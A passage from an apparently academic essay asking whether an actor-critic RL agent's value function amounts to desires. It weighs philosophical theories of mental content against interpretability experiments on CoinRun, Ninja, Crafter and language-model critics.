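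In CoinRun, touching the coin satisfies both clauses of Whyte's rule, so the rule picks it out. Falling into a pit also ends the level, but it doesn't reinforce the jump that led there. However, the level ends because the software ends it, not because the agent is satiated. When the next level loads, the critic responds to coins as strongly as before. Without a real counterpart to satiation, Whyte's rule differs from Dretske's only in excluding flukes.

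Whyte planned to start from basic desires. If we knew what satisfied them, we could work out what the agent's beliefs mean, since a true belief is one that leads to actions that satisfy the desires behind them. We could then use the beliefs to work out the contents of the remaining desires. Chandler objects that working out what a belief means requires the satisfaction conditions of every desire it could combine with, including those the method hasn't reached yet. The analogous problem in CoinRun concerns features like open ground, which raise V although the game gives no reward for them. But the reward theory covers only intrinsic desires, and a defender can deny that the agent has an intrinsic desire for open ground. Chandler's objection is therefore less of a problem for the reward theory than for Whyte's theory of human desires.

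### What the mechanism is for

Teleosemantics is the view that a representation's content depends on its function. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* credits Ruth Millikan's 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* with the first full formulation. On this view, a desire's function is to bring about its own satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this is better than defining a desire as any state that disposes someone to act. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will lead to a double fault may serve that way because of the belief. The belief causes the fault, but causing faults is not its function, so the player doesn't count as wanting one.

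Millikan's rule, as Shea reports it, starts from whatever uses the representation and bases content on the most direct explanation of how that use led to success in the past. A condition that had to hold for the use to succeed gives the representation its descriptive content, and an outcome that the representation had to produce gives it directive content. The update rule uses V to adjust the actor. Updates that relied on a wall unit led to more reward when there was a coin to touch, so the unit's content concerns coins.

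That answer depends on taking the function from the particular history of training. Millikan also lets learned states derive their functions from that of the mechanism that did the learning, and Shea points out that this can leave them very unspecific. Classical conditioning evolved to pick up something useful that correlates with a pattern in the input. Until behavior depends on the new association, the association's only function is to track something of that kind. Critic training is similar because its designers built it to estimate future reward from any features that help, so a coin unit and a wall unit would both have the derived function of tracking something that predicts reward. The content would then be the same for every useful feature, and there would be little point in finding out which features the critic used.

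Karen Neander ties content to what a system can discriminate. On this view, the frog's cell represents something small, dark and moving, and snapping at a pellet is not an error, because the detector responds to the pellet as it does to a fly. A wall unit would likewise represent a wall. Of the theories considered here, Neander's is closest to what a researcher can measure by changing the input and watching V.

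Shea objects that contents of this kind explain failure poorly. If a toad moves to a place full of small dark moving things that are not food, it will do badly, and the natural explanation is that it keeps mistaking them for food. Neander can't give this explanation, because on her account the toad represents them correctly. Shea also objects that she needs an additional principle to make the content something in the world rather than something on the retina. The same problem arises for the critic, since without such a principle its content could be a vertical edge in the pixels rather than a wall.

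A desire with Neander's kind of content would be satisfied when the agent reached the wall, whether or not it had touched a coin. Anyone who thinks that an agent at the wall without a coin has failed to get what it wanted needs a different theory. The agent has not fulfilled its designers' purpose, but it may still have got what it wanted.

### Correlations that explain success

Shea tests theories of content by whether they make representations useful in explaining behavior, and gives little weight to intuitions about what a frog's cell or a brain region represents. Some mechanisms can be explained without representations. The firing pin of a rifle, for example, moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement causes the bullet to leave the barrel. Saying that the pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger would add nothing to this mechanical description.

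Shea's theory starts with a task function, which is an outcome that a system produces robustly, in response to different inputs and under different external conditions. The outcome must also have become established through natural selection, learning or its contribution to an organism's survival, or a designer must have built the system to produce it. A state then represents a condition C if its correlation with C directly helps to explain how the system performs this function, without relying on a further correlation between C and something else. The frog's cell correlates with both flies and small dark things. Its correlation with flies directly explains how the frog gets fed, while its correlation with small dark things explains this only because small dark things are mostly flies.

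Touching the coin qualifies as a task function of the CoinRun agent on its training levels. The agent does it across different layouts and enemies, and it learned to do it because reward followed. A unit that responds only to walls helps the agent learn this only because coins stand near walls. Walls are therefore related to coins in the way that small dark things are related to flies, and Shea's theory implies that the unit represents a coin.

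Shea accepts a similar result in a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski. Imaginary animals called kimus like the red light of the setting sun, so they climb hills at dusk. This keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt only in the valleys. Living kimus may never have met a snorf. Pietroski thinks they obviously represent redness and nothing about snorfs. Shea replies that if kimus are as simple as the frog's circuit, their internal state represents the direction free of snorfs, because that explains why the behavior survived. A critic with a wall unit is in a similar position.

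Shea also offers a rough test for finding such contents, which is to consider which condition's correlation with a state would most affect success if it were made stronger or weaker, with everything else held fixed. Suppose a wall unit predicts coins correctly 95% of the time and fails at walls in the middle of a level. If it predicted coins correctly 100% of the time, V would be more accurate and training would probably go better. If it detected walls more accurately but predicted coins no better, that would not help. The test excludes gerrymandered conditions such as "a coin is ahead and nothing else in the network is malfunctioning", which would correlate even better with success but make poor causal explanations.

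Applying this to a critic is complicated. When λ is 1 and the critic only reduces noise, the unit's correlation with coins would help explain why the agent learned in a practical amount of time. The correlation still contributes to success, but more weakly than the frog's cell does each time the frog eats.

Shea also set beliefs and desires aside and aimed the theory at states whose contents don't depend on consciousness or on giving reasons to others. A critic's features seem to be states of this kind. Shea's theory doesn't address whether any such state amounts to a desire.

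The most serious complication is that the critic's states have descriptive rather than directive content. In Shea's terms, descriptive content is correct if a condition holds, and directive content is satisfied if the condition comes about. A state has directive content if its producing the condition is part of what explains success. A motor command to raise an arm has directive content, and Shea suggests that a state in the orbitofrontal cortex may too, with the content "get sugar". No unit in the critic has the job of producing contact with a coin in this way. The coin unit represents that there is a coin ahead, and V represents roughly how much reward is on the way.

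A reward theorist can add that the agent desires whatever the coin unit represents, since this representation drives its learning. Taken literally, this means the agent desires that there be a coin ahead, but it gains nothing by standing in front of one. The most reasonable fix is to take the object of the desire from the task function, so that the agent desires to touch the coin. The training history would then supply most of the desire's content, and the feature would do little more than give the agent a representation through which to have the desire.

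### Tan's pole-balancing agent

In a 2019 undergraduate thesis at Brown, Tan applied Shea's theory in detail to an actor-critic agent. The agent's task is CartPole, in which it pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a freely hinged pole on the cart from falling.

Tan argues that the agent meets three conditions taken from Shea. One is that it produces an outcome robustly, which it does because its move leaves the pole more upright than before, whichever way the pole was tipping. An agent that always pushed right would not meet this condition, because it would succeed with a hinge that let the pole tip only to the right but fail with an ordinary one.

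The second condition is that some stabilizing process explains the outcome. A ball bouncing around a box may always leave through a hole eventually, but only by accident. Tan's agent balances the pole because feedback changed its preferences. Tan uses Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human that appears by chance in a swamp and has no ancestors, to show that evolution isn't necessary. If Swampman tries an apple, finds that it relieves his hunger and learns to reach for apples, then learning has stabilized his behavior without natural selection.

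The third condition is that the agent exploits correlations between its internal states and relevant conditions. Tan considers three quantities:

| Quantity | Content according to Tan |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | The reward was higher or lower than expected; adjust the estimate by a corresponding amount |
| Value estimate | The average payoff if the agent took this action many times |
| Reward r | The reward actually received, which the agent treats as a reward |

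Following Shea's earlier work, Tan holds that the prediction error has a descriptive part and a directive part. The error correlates perfectly with the difference between actual and expected reward, because the program calculates it from those two numbers. Tan rejects the alternative that it represents the difference between the actual reward and the objective average, which is the payoff the action yields in the long run. The actual reward will often differ from the objective average even when the agent's estimate is perfect, and such a difference is no reason to change the estimate.

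This argument would also count against the ordinary prediction error. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent correctly estimates its value at 5. The ordinary error is then −5 or 5, so the program changes the estimate every time even though it is right. A better reason for Tan's conclusion is that the difference from the objective average cannot correct a wrong estimate. If the estimate were 2, the ordinary error would average 3 and push the estimate up toward 5, but the difference from the objective average would still average 0.

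Tan derives the value estimate's content from how the actor uses it. In Tan's description, the critic produces an estimate for each action, and the actor favors the action with the higher estimate. The CoinRun actor doesn't receive V, so this part of the argument doesn't apply there. V can still count as an estimate of future reward because of how the update rule uses it.

Tan's argument about r is meant to show that the agent has desires. Tan observes that r comes first in the subtraction r − V, so a higher reward than expected makes the agent favor the action that led to it. If the program computed V − r instead, the agent would learn to seek outcomes worse than it expected. Tan concludes that the agent "constitutes" r as a reward, which is what the reward theory requires.

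In OpenAI's version of CartPole, which Tan cites, the software sets r to 1 on every step until the episode ends, however far the pole is leaning. Because r doesn't vary with the angle, it can't represent how upright the pole is. Tan's account differs from this standard setup in having the critic compute r from the new state of the pole. If the critic did that, the agent's own representation of the pole would help to produce the learning signal, and the received-reward version of the theory would apply neatly.

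Even if the agent has a desire, Tan never says what it is for. The obvious candidate is the pole's being upright, since Tan names that as the agent's task function. But the thesis treats r as the reward, which suggests a desire for the reward number, and a desire for the episode to continue would fit the OpenAI version just as well. Tan's argument supports the claim that a simple learning program can have states with content, but it doesn't show how those contents determine what a desire is for.

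### Interpreting the agent from outside

Interpretationists think that an agent wants whatever the best overall interpretation of its behavior attributes to it, and that it is a mistake to look for a mechanism that fixes content. Shea distinguishes his theory from such views because he takes content to exist whether or not anyone finds it useful to mention. On the training levels, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to get to the right-hand end" predict the same moves, so an interpretationist has no grounds for choosing between them until the agent does something that only one of them predicts. Interpretationism could be the right theory of what the agent wants, but it would give no special authority to the critic, which plays no part in a trained agent's moves.

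For a critic whose only relevant unit responds to the wall, the theories give these answers:

| Theory | Content | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Touching the coin, or receiving the 10 | Same answer whatever the critic responds to |
| Whyte | Touching the coin | The software ends the level; nothing is satiated |
| Millikan | A coin, or anything that predicts reward | Depends on which history sets the function |
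| Neander | The wall | Reaching the wall without the coin is no failure |
| Shea | A coin ahead | Describes a situation without directing the agent to anything |
| Interpretationism | The coin or the right-hand end | Makes no use of the critic |

Shea's theory seems the best starting point because it accounts for errors and was built for systems with many interacting parts, including trained networks. But anyone who expects a desire to reflect what the agent can tell apart will find it hard to accept what the theory implies about the wall unit, which makes Neander's theory a serious alternative.

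### Unknown, indeterminate or strange

Even assuming that the agent has a desire, testing its critic could leave the content in any of three conditions. First, the content may be unknown. If Neander's theory is right and every frame so far has contained both a coin and a wall, there is already a fact about which of them the unit can discriminate, but nobody has found it out. Frames with the coin and the wall in different places would settle the matter.

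The content may instead be indeterminate, in which case new frames won't help. Shea allows that the content of the frog's cell doesn't distinguish between a flying insect and a flying nutritious object, because both explain the frog's success equally well and nothing else in so simple a system separates them. In CoinRun, touching the coin and completing the level are a single event in the code, and the content may be indeterminate between them in the same way. Shea leaves open whether such a system has several closely related contents or one content that ordinary words are too precise to express. Content can be more determinate in systems with more parts, because the contents of the parts have to fit together to explain success jointly.

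If Shea's theory implies that the content is "coin" and Neander's implies that it is "wall", each theory assigns a definite content, and the uncertainty is about which theory is true. Their disagreement would make the content indeterminate only if no fact favored either theory.

Finally, the content may be determinate but strange. If a unit responds only to one particular arrangement of tiles, then on Neander's theory it has a definite content, though one that no observer would have guessed from watching the agent collect coins. The lack of an ordinary word for this content doesn't make it indeterminate, and it would be wrong to replace it with "coin" just because that sounds more like something an agent would want. Some strange desires might even be impossible to satisfy. De Font Reaulx imagines Kurt, who optimizes for holiness, and points out that this could fully explain Kurt's psychology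 even if nothing in the world is holy.

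## Testing which features the critic responds to

The easiest way to test whether a critic responds to coins is to compare its average V on frames from play with and without a coin in view, but this shows very little in CoinRun because the coin is at the end of the level. In frames with a coin, the agent has already survived most of the pits and has few steps left, so even a critic that ignored coins would give those frames higher values.

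It helps to compare frames from the same stage of a level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did this for frames with and without a coin. But averaging over frames can hide a response. If an object raises V by 2 in half of the frames and lowers it by 2 in the rest, its average effect is zero.

### Gradient attribution

Attribution divides the credit for a single output among the pixels of the frame or the units of a layer. The simplest version takes the derivative of V with respect to each pixel, which is how fast V would change if that pixel changed slightly. A saliency map shows these derivatives drawn over the frame.

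A derivative can miss a large contribution. Suppose a coin unit adds 6 to V for each unit of activity, but only up to an activity of 1. If a coin drives the activity a to 2, the derivative is zero, although silencing the unit would cost 6. The method of integrated gradients avoids this by raising the activity from zero to its actual level and averaging the derivative along the way:

attribution = a × ∫₀¹ V′(αa) dα

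Here the derivative is 6 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 3. Multiplying by 2 gives the correct answer, 6. The attributions of all the units in a layer add up to V for the frame minus V with the whole layer silent.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied this method to an agent they had trained for about two billion steps on an early version of CoinRun, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic algorithm. They calculated attributions for the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which process the image, and looked for a few combinations of units that accounted for most of the attribution. These combinations responded to recognizable objects, including coins, enemies moving left and stationary buzzsaws. Coins usually raised V and enemies usually lowered it.

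This version of the game shows the agent's speed in the top left corner of the frame, and the coin feature also responded strongly to the white square there that means "moving right at full speed". The disjunction problem therefore arises for a real network, since someone has to decide whether the feature represents a coin or a coin-or-full-speed.

The method also revealed apparent mistakes. V, which estimates the discounted chance of finishing the level, once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background was next to a wall. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% because the agent's own crouching figure activated the buzzsaw feature. Whether these are mistakes depends on the theory of content. On Shea's theory, the first case is plausibly an error about a coin, but on Neander's, the feature may have correctly registered a yellowish curve.

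Some attributions had the wrong sign. Hilton and colleagues suspected that this happened because certain objects appear together. If V should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same outputs on the training levels, but in the second case the wall appears to lower V.

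Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already questioned the conclusions researchers drew from saliency maps. They found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers. Forty offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with a more direct test.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and according to a popular explanation, agents learn to aim at tunnels through the bricks. When they shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the highlighting on the tunnel became weaker or stronger depending on where the tunnel was. In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Falsifying that score in four different ways hurt the agent's play by different amounts but left the saliency maps much the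 same. They also found no substantial relationship between an enemy's salience and its distance from the player, although enemies had seemed more salient when they were close.

The Amidar score result concerns how well the agent played, so it is more informative about the actor than the critic. The Breakout result is a problem for interpreting either one. The highlighted region did affect the network's output, but "tunnel" was the researchers' description of it, and they couldn't use the map to check whether that description was right.

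### Probes and mutual information

A linear probe directly tests a description of what the critic's features represent. A researcher records the features on many frames, labels each frame "coin" or "no coin", and fits a weighted sum of the features that predicts the label. If the probe accurately predicts the labels of new frames, the features contain information about coins that a weighted sum can extract.

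However, the probe has its own weights, which may be nothing like the ones that produce V. Suppose a critic has one feature for coins and one for background color, and computes V = 4 × coin + 0 × background + 1. A probe could read the background color perfectly, even though changing the background feature would never change V.

A probe can also succeed by picking up something related to its label. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) reports an attempt to decode value from a transformer that had learned to find rewards. Decoding worked best with a discount factor of 0.4, at which value fades too quickly to be much use more than two steps from the reward. The paper concludes that the network probably learned the spatial layout of its environment rather than a value function. Positions near a reward have high values, so a map of positions is enough for a value probe to score well.

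Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, trained a linear probe to predict a language model's chance of solving a problem from its internal activity and measures of its uncertainty. The probe was competitive with a separate critic as large as the model, and often more accurate. They then built a training method that subtracts the probe's prediction from the reward. Before that, the model's activity contained an estimate of its success, but the estimate had no role in learning, and that role is what matters to a reward theorist.

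Mutual information measures how much the features Z reveal about a variable Y without assuming that a weighted sum can extract it:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Suppose half of all frames contain a coin, and a unit's activity is 0 in frames without a coin and 1 or −1, equally often, in frames with a coin. A linear probe on this unit would fail to detect the coin, because the unit's average activity is 0 in both cases. But its activity always reveals whether there is a coin, so the mutual information is one bit.

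Like a probe, this measure shows only what information the features contain. It also has to be estimated from samples, which is hard when observations have thousands of pixels. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) note that their estimator sometimes underestimates the information in observations. The features can then seem to contain more information than the observations they came from, which is impossible.

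### Two objects and four frames

If the coin and the wall always appear together, a probe that detects one also detects the other, and the features have the same mutual information with both. To separate them, a researcher needs frames that contain only one. Suppose a researcher makes four versions of a frame, changing nothing but these two objects, and an invented critic gives these values:

| | No wall | Wall |
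|---|---|---|
| No coin | 1 | 6 |
| Coin | 3 | 9 |

Adding the coin raises V by 2 when there is no wall and by 3 when there is one, for an average effect of 2.5. Adding the wall raises V by 5 without a coin and by 6 with one, for an average effect of 5.5. The critic responds to both objects, but about twice as much to the wall.

The training levels contain only frames with neither object, worth 1, and frames with both, worth 9. Many other critics give the same two values:

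| Critic | Neither | Coin alone | Wall alone | Both | Average coin effect | Average wall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Coin only | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Wall only | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

The two average effects always add up to 8, the difference between "both" and "neither". Training determines that total but not how it is split between the two effects. If 1 and 9 are the correct values, none of these critics makes an error on the training levels, so more training on those levels gives no reason to change one critic into another.

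The last two critics have identical average effects, although one assigns high value only when there is a coin at a wall, and the other does so when there is either a coin or a wall. A researcher should therefore report all four values. On Neander's theory, these values could settle what the critic's features represent, while on Dretske's they have no bearing on that question.

V's outputs for the two missing frames were never checked during training, so they are accidents in a sense. They still show how the critic combines its inputs, provided that the edit doesn't disrupt the network in some other way. A researcher can test for disruption by making changes that shouldn't matter, such as moving a background decoration, and seeing whether V stays the same.

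### Editing the frame

Many edits change more than intended. Saliency methods often blur or gray out a patch, producing images the game never would. Atrey and colleagues recommend changing the game's internal state and letting the game render the new frame. Even then, the edit may alter something relevant besides its target, which they call a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, deleting the wall in CoinRun might also open up ground beyond it, and V might respond to the ground.

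Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, ran a two-by-two test on a PPO critic. The agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft that gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes each of 22 achievements. One of these is collecting a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 frames from just before the agent's first diamond of an episode and removed the pickaxe, the visible diamonds or both. In 95.6% of the frames, V was highest when both were present.

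They concluded that the critic had learned when a diamond is collectible, not just that diamonds are associated with reward. The ordering alone doesn't show this, because the invented critic above also gives its highest value to the frame with both objects, even though the coin adds nearly as much value without the wall as with it. If a critic has learned the rule, a diamond should add more value when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't.

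Naderi and colleagues found that in 98.5% of frames where the agent's health was low, seeing water raised V more if the agent was thirsty than if it wasn't. This is better evidence that the critic combines the sight of water with the agent's thirst.

They also point out two limits of the diamond test. They replaced the diamonds with stone, which wasn't a neutral replacement because the agent can mine it. Every frame also came from just before a success, so the test doesn't show how the critic responds to diamonds in the distance.

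In another experiment, more relevant to finding desires, they swapped the agent's inventory between early and late frames of the same episode. The late inventory lowered V in both scenes in 89.1% of 10,000 episodes, apparently because the critic uses the inventory to estimate how many achievements remain. Making a pickaxe earns a reward, but having one usually lowers V, since the agent has already received that reward. The sign of V's response to an object therefore doesn't show whether the agent wants that object.

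### Editing the network's activity

Changing internal activity tests whether a feature matters to the output, whatever caused the feature to be active. Hilton and colleagues did this with the features they had found. If v is the direction of a feature in the layer's activity a, they replaced a with

a − (a·v / v·v) v

before passing it on. This removes the part of the activity that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They then tested each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused it to fail:

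| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits mostly affected their intended targets, which is good evidence that the labels were roughly right. (Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise in the last column.) But the agent without the buzzsaw feature did much better than the original agent when buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. Removing one feature can make the network seem less dependent on an object than it is.

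These failure rates also partly reflect the actor's behavior, and the actor shared almost the whole network with the critic. To show that V depends on a feature, a researcher has to measure how V changes when that feature changes.

When the actor and critic share a layer, a neuron's effect on one is easy to confuse with its effect on the other. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that plays Pong with three active neurons in such a layer. One neuron's activity, taken alone, barely predicts which action the agent will choose, but its correlation with V is 0.52. Removing it lowers the score from +19.4 to +7.4. Since V has no influence on how a trained agent plays, the actor must use the neuron too, probably in combination with the other two. The study's explanation, that the neuron is a value encoder, is therefore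 incomplete.

Work on language models shows that features which detect a concept often have little effect on the output. Sparse autoencoders re-express a model's activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that the features best matched to a concept in the input were relatively ineffective at changing what the model wrote, while other features were much more effective. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tested AI agents as interpretability researchers, several agents found features that separated texts almost perfectly, but very few of those features reliably steered the output.

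In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, and found that fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough for the prediction. Silencing the top 1% of these "value neurons" in one layer cut a model's accuracy on math problems from 75.2% to 37.0%, while accuracy was 77.0% when the same number of random neurons were silenced. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points.

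The random control makes this evidence better than a probe alone, but Xu and colleagues call it preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activity. A model that gets worse at math has lost something it needs for math, but that might not be an estimate of its chances of success. The neurons' predictions were also not much better than predictions from the length of the question alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, while question length scored 0.62.

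Researchers can now sometimes explain how features work together. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. They found units that store the direction in which the agent will push a box from each location, and connections that extend these plans forward from the boxes and backward from the goals. Their account is much fuller than a list of objects, but it mainly concerns the agent's plans rather than its value estimates.

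### When the critic barely responds

A critic may fail to respond to something that affects future reward. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied critics for language models that solve math problems. The researchers stopped a response at various points, had the model finish it many times from each point, and used the share of correct answers as an independent estimate of value. This share often changed sharply from one point to the next while the critic's estimate stayed nearly flat. The critics could still tell good responses from bad ones overall.

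Part of the explanation is the training target. The reward R comes only at the end, and with the common settings γ = λ = 1 the critic has to predict that same number at every point. For predictions v with mean v̄, the average squared error is

mean of (v − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of v

If R is 1 and the critic predicts 0.2 and then 0.8, the mean squared error is 0.34, of which 0.25 comes from the average prediction being 0.5 and 0.09 from the variation around that average. Predicting 0.5 both times would remove the 0.09. With unlimited data, the critic would still do best by tracking real changes in the chance of success, because responses that reach promising points succeed more often. In practice, neighboring points also have almost identical inputs, so training pushes their values in similar directions. When Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated points per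 response, its error fell by 36% at the point 30% of the way through, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%.

If an object has no effect on V, the cause may be how the critic was trained rather than that the object is irrelevant to reward. On the predicted-reward version of the theory, the agent would still lack the corresponding desire.

### Readable features and varied levels

We can find the right description of a feature only if a reasonably simple one exists. Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only after training on many different game levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, that features at a given level of abstraction tend to be interpretable if and only if training is diverse enough at that level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the interpretable features detected objects. The game has only a few visual patterns and simple rules, and the features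 in the layers that dealt with those were hard to interpret.

To test the idea, they trained two agents on each of several numbers of levels. Two researchers then rated how interpretable each agent's features were without being told the number. Averaging the results gives:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
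| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The ratings were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues consider the hypothesis highly unproven, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is large. When they examined an agent trained on 100 levels, its V rose smoothly as it moved through a level, as if it had memorized how many steps were left. The features behind that rise responded to irrelevant background objects.

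## When the critic tells levels apart by their backgrounds

Training a critic for accuracy encourages it to rely on irrelevant background objects, as the critic of Hilton and colleagues' 100-level agent apparently did. The value of a frame depends on everything between the agent and the reward, most of which is off the screen, whereas the best action usually depends on what is nearby, such as a pit just ahead.

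On a new level, a critic can only estimate what lies ahead from what is typical of the game. But agents usually train on a fixed set of levels that they replay many times. In the easier standard Procgen setup, an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, or about 125,000 steps per level. Anything in the frame that identifies the level then also indicates how much of it is left.

### Two openings in Ninja

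Raileanu and Fergus illustrate this with two training levels of Ninja, a platform game in which the agent gets 10 for reaching the goal and nothing for anything else. The goal is always to the right. Both levels open with the same arrangement of agent, bombs and platform, so the best action is the same in both. Level 1 has a black background, and a PPO agent finishes it in 24 steps. Level 2 has a blue background and takes the agent 50 steps. With their discount factor of 0.999, the opening values are

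Level 1: 10 × 0.999²⁴ ≈ 9.76

Level 2: 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 9.51

A critic that ignored the background would have to give both frames the same value, and its best compromise would be about 9.64. A critic can get both values right by giving black backgrounds a higher value than blue ones. The trained critic did give the first opening a higher value.

The gap of 0.25 is small, but levels also differ in difficulty. The PPO agents averaged 7.3 on their Ninja training levels, so they missed the goal in about 27% of episodes. A level that the agent nearly always fails has a value close to 0, so recognizing such a level by its background improves the critic's predictions far more than recognizing a long level.

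The background changes slightly along each level, so it can also indicate the agent's position. In one Ninja level, the value estimates of an agent trained on 200 levels rose in nearly a straight line from start to finish, as the true values do. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. In most Procgen games, agents trained on more levels had less accurate critics but did better on new levels.

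Raileanu and Fergus also took 1,000 frames from 20 training levels and made ten versions of each with different backgrounds. The PPO agent's values changed more than the advantages predicted by a different agent. This comparison is a little unfair, because advantages are much smaller than values. But in some cases, the values of the agent trained on 10,000 levels changed less than those advantages did. So the background affects V, and training on more levels can weaken the effect. The experiment doesn't show that the critic uses a background as a label for a particular level. To test that, a researcher could put Level 1's background behind Level 2's objects and see whether V moved from 9.51 toward 9.76.

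The actor needs much less of this information because it learns from differences between actions. If the agent otherwise plays perfectly, wasting one step at the start lowers the value by 0.0098 in Level 1 and 0.0095 in Level 2. The difference between the two levels' values is about a thousand times the difference between these two reductions.

### How much the features reveal about the level

Garcin and colleagues give an example in which the actor and the critic need almost entirely different information. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The specifications and the number and order of parts differ between levels. An ideal actor needs only two internal states, "accept this part" and "reject this part". An ideal critic needs to represent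 how many parts are left, because that determines how much reward remains. If the agent had to act on the critic's features alone, it couldn't tell good parts from bad ones, and its best policy would be to reject everything to keep the episode going.

To measure how well features identify the level, they used I(Z; L), the mutual information between the features Z and the level L. With 200 equally common levels, it can be at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A feature that only separated 100 levels with black backgrounds from 100 with blue ones would provide one bit. They trained PPO agents on Procgen with a shared encoder and with separate ones. Relative to the shared encoder, the separate encoders contained this much more or less information:

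| Information about | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which level the frame comes from | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the situation | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two frames | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two frames are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Features can carry information about the level even when the agent hasn't learned a shortcut. If some assembly lines have many more defective parts than others, even the ideal actor's features give a clue to the level, because "reject" is the right answer more often on those lines. Still, Garcin and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse an agent does on new levels than on its training levels, and this limit rises with the amount of level information in the actor's features but doesn't depend on the critic's features.

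The rise in the actor's information about value is surprising because nothing trains a separate actor to predict value. With separate encoders, the critic can influence the actor only through the advantage estimates. These might lead the agent into situations whose frames contain more information about value, or they might train the actor's encoder to extract more of the information in each frame. The frames did contain more information about value, but the share that reached the actor's features stayed about the same, at 89% with a shared encoder and 90% with a separate one. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the critic affects which data the actor collects.

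Their results for level information are less tidy. When they gave the critic an extra training objective that arranges its features by differences in value, the separate actor kept 60% of the level information, up from 52%. A change in the data can't easily explain this, because the agent doesn't choose its levels and they were about as easy to identify from the frames as before. The critic's training seems to have affected the actor's features too.

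The critic influenced where the agent went, and a reward theorist might welcome these findings because desires are supposed to do that. But it led the agent toward frames that were more informative about value, which is different from leading it toward whatever the critic's features represent.

### Memorization and separate critics

Even when level information is of no use, temporal-difference learning can push a critic toward memorizing. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed how the errors in a table of values shrink during training. They split the errors into components, each with a number κ that describes how it changes from one state to the next. A component that stays the same has κ = 1, and one that flips sign at every step has κ = −1. After training time t, the remaining share of a component's error is

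exp(−t(1 − γκ))

With γ = 0.999, the rate 1 − γκ is 0.001 for the constant component and 1.999 for the flipping one. The table therefore learns abrupt differences between neighboring states about 2,000 times as fast as their overall level.

Lyle and colleagues argue that networks that fit such abrupt differences early in training develop features that treat each state separately. They tested this by updating a network on one state and recording how its outputs for other states changed. In Procgen agents trained on ten levels, critics with their own encoders behaved most like lookup tables early in training. They also trained new networks to copy the finished PPO policies, and in several games the copies did better than the originals on new levels.

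Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, took the opposite approach and gave the critic the level's identity directly. In one design, the critic has a common encoder and a separate output for each level. The actor never receives the level's identity, and the critic is discarded after training.

The Ninja levels show why this might help. Suppose that λ = 1, so that an action's credit is the actual return minus V, and that the agent usually plays perfectly. The opening actions then receive this much credit:

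| Action | One value for both levels (9.64) | A value for each level |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, move right | +0.125 | 0 |
| Level 1, waste a step | +0.116 | −0.010 |
| Level 2, move right | −0.125 | 0 |
| Level 2, waste a step | −0.135 | −0.010 |

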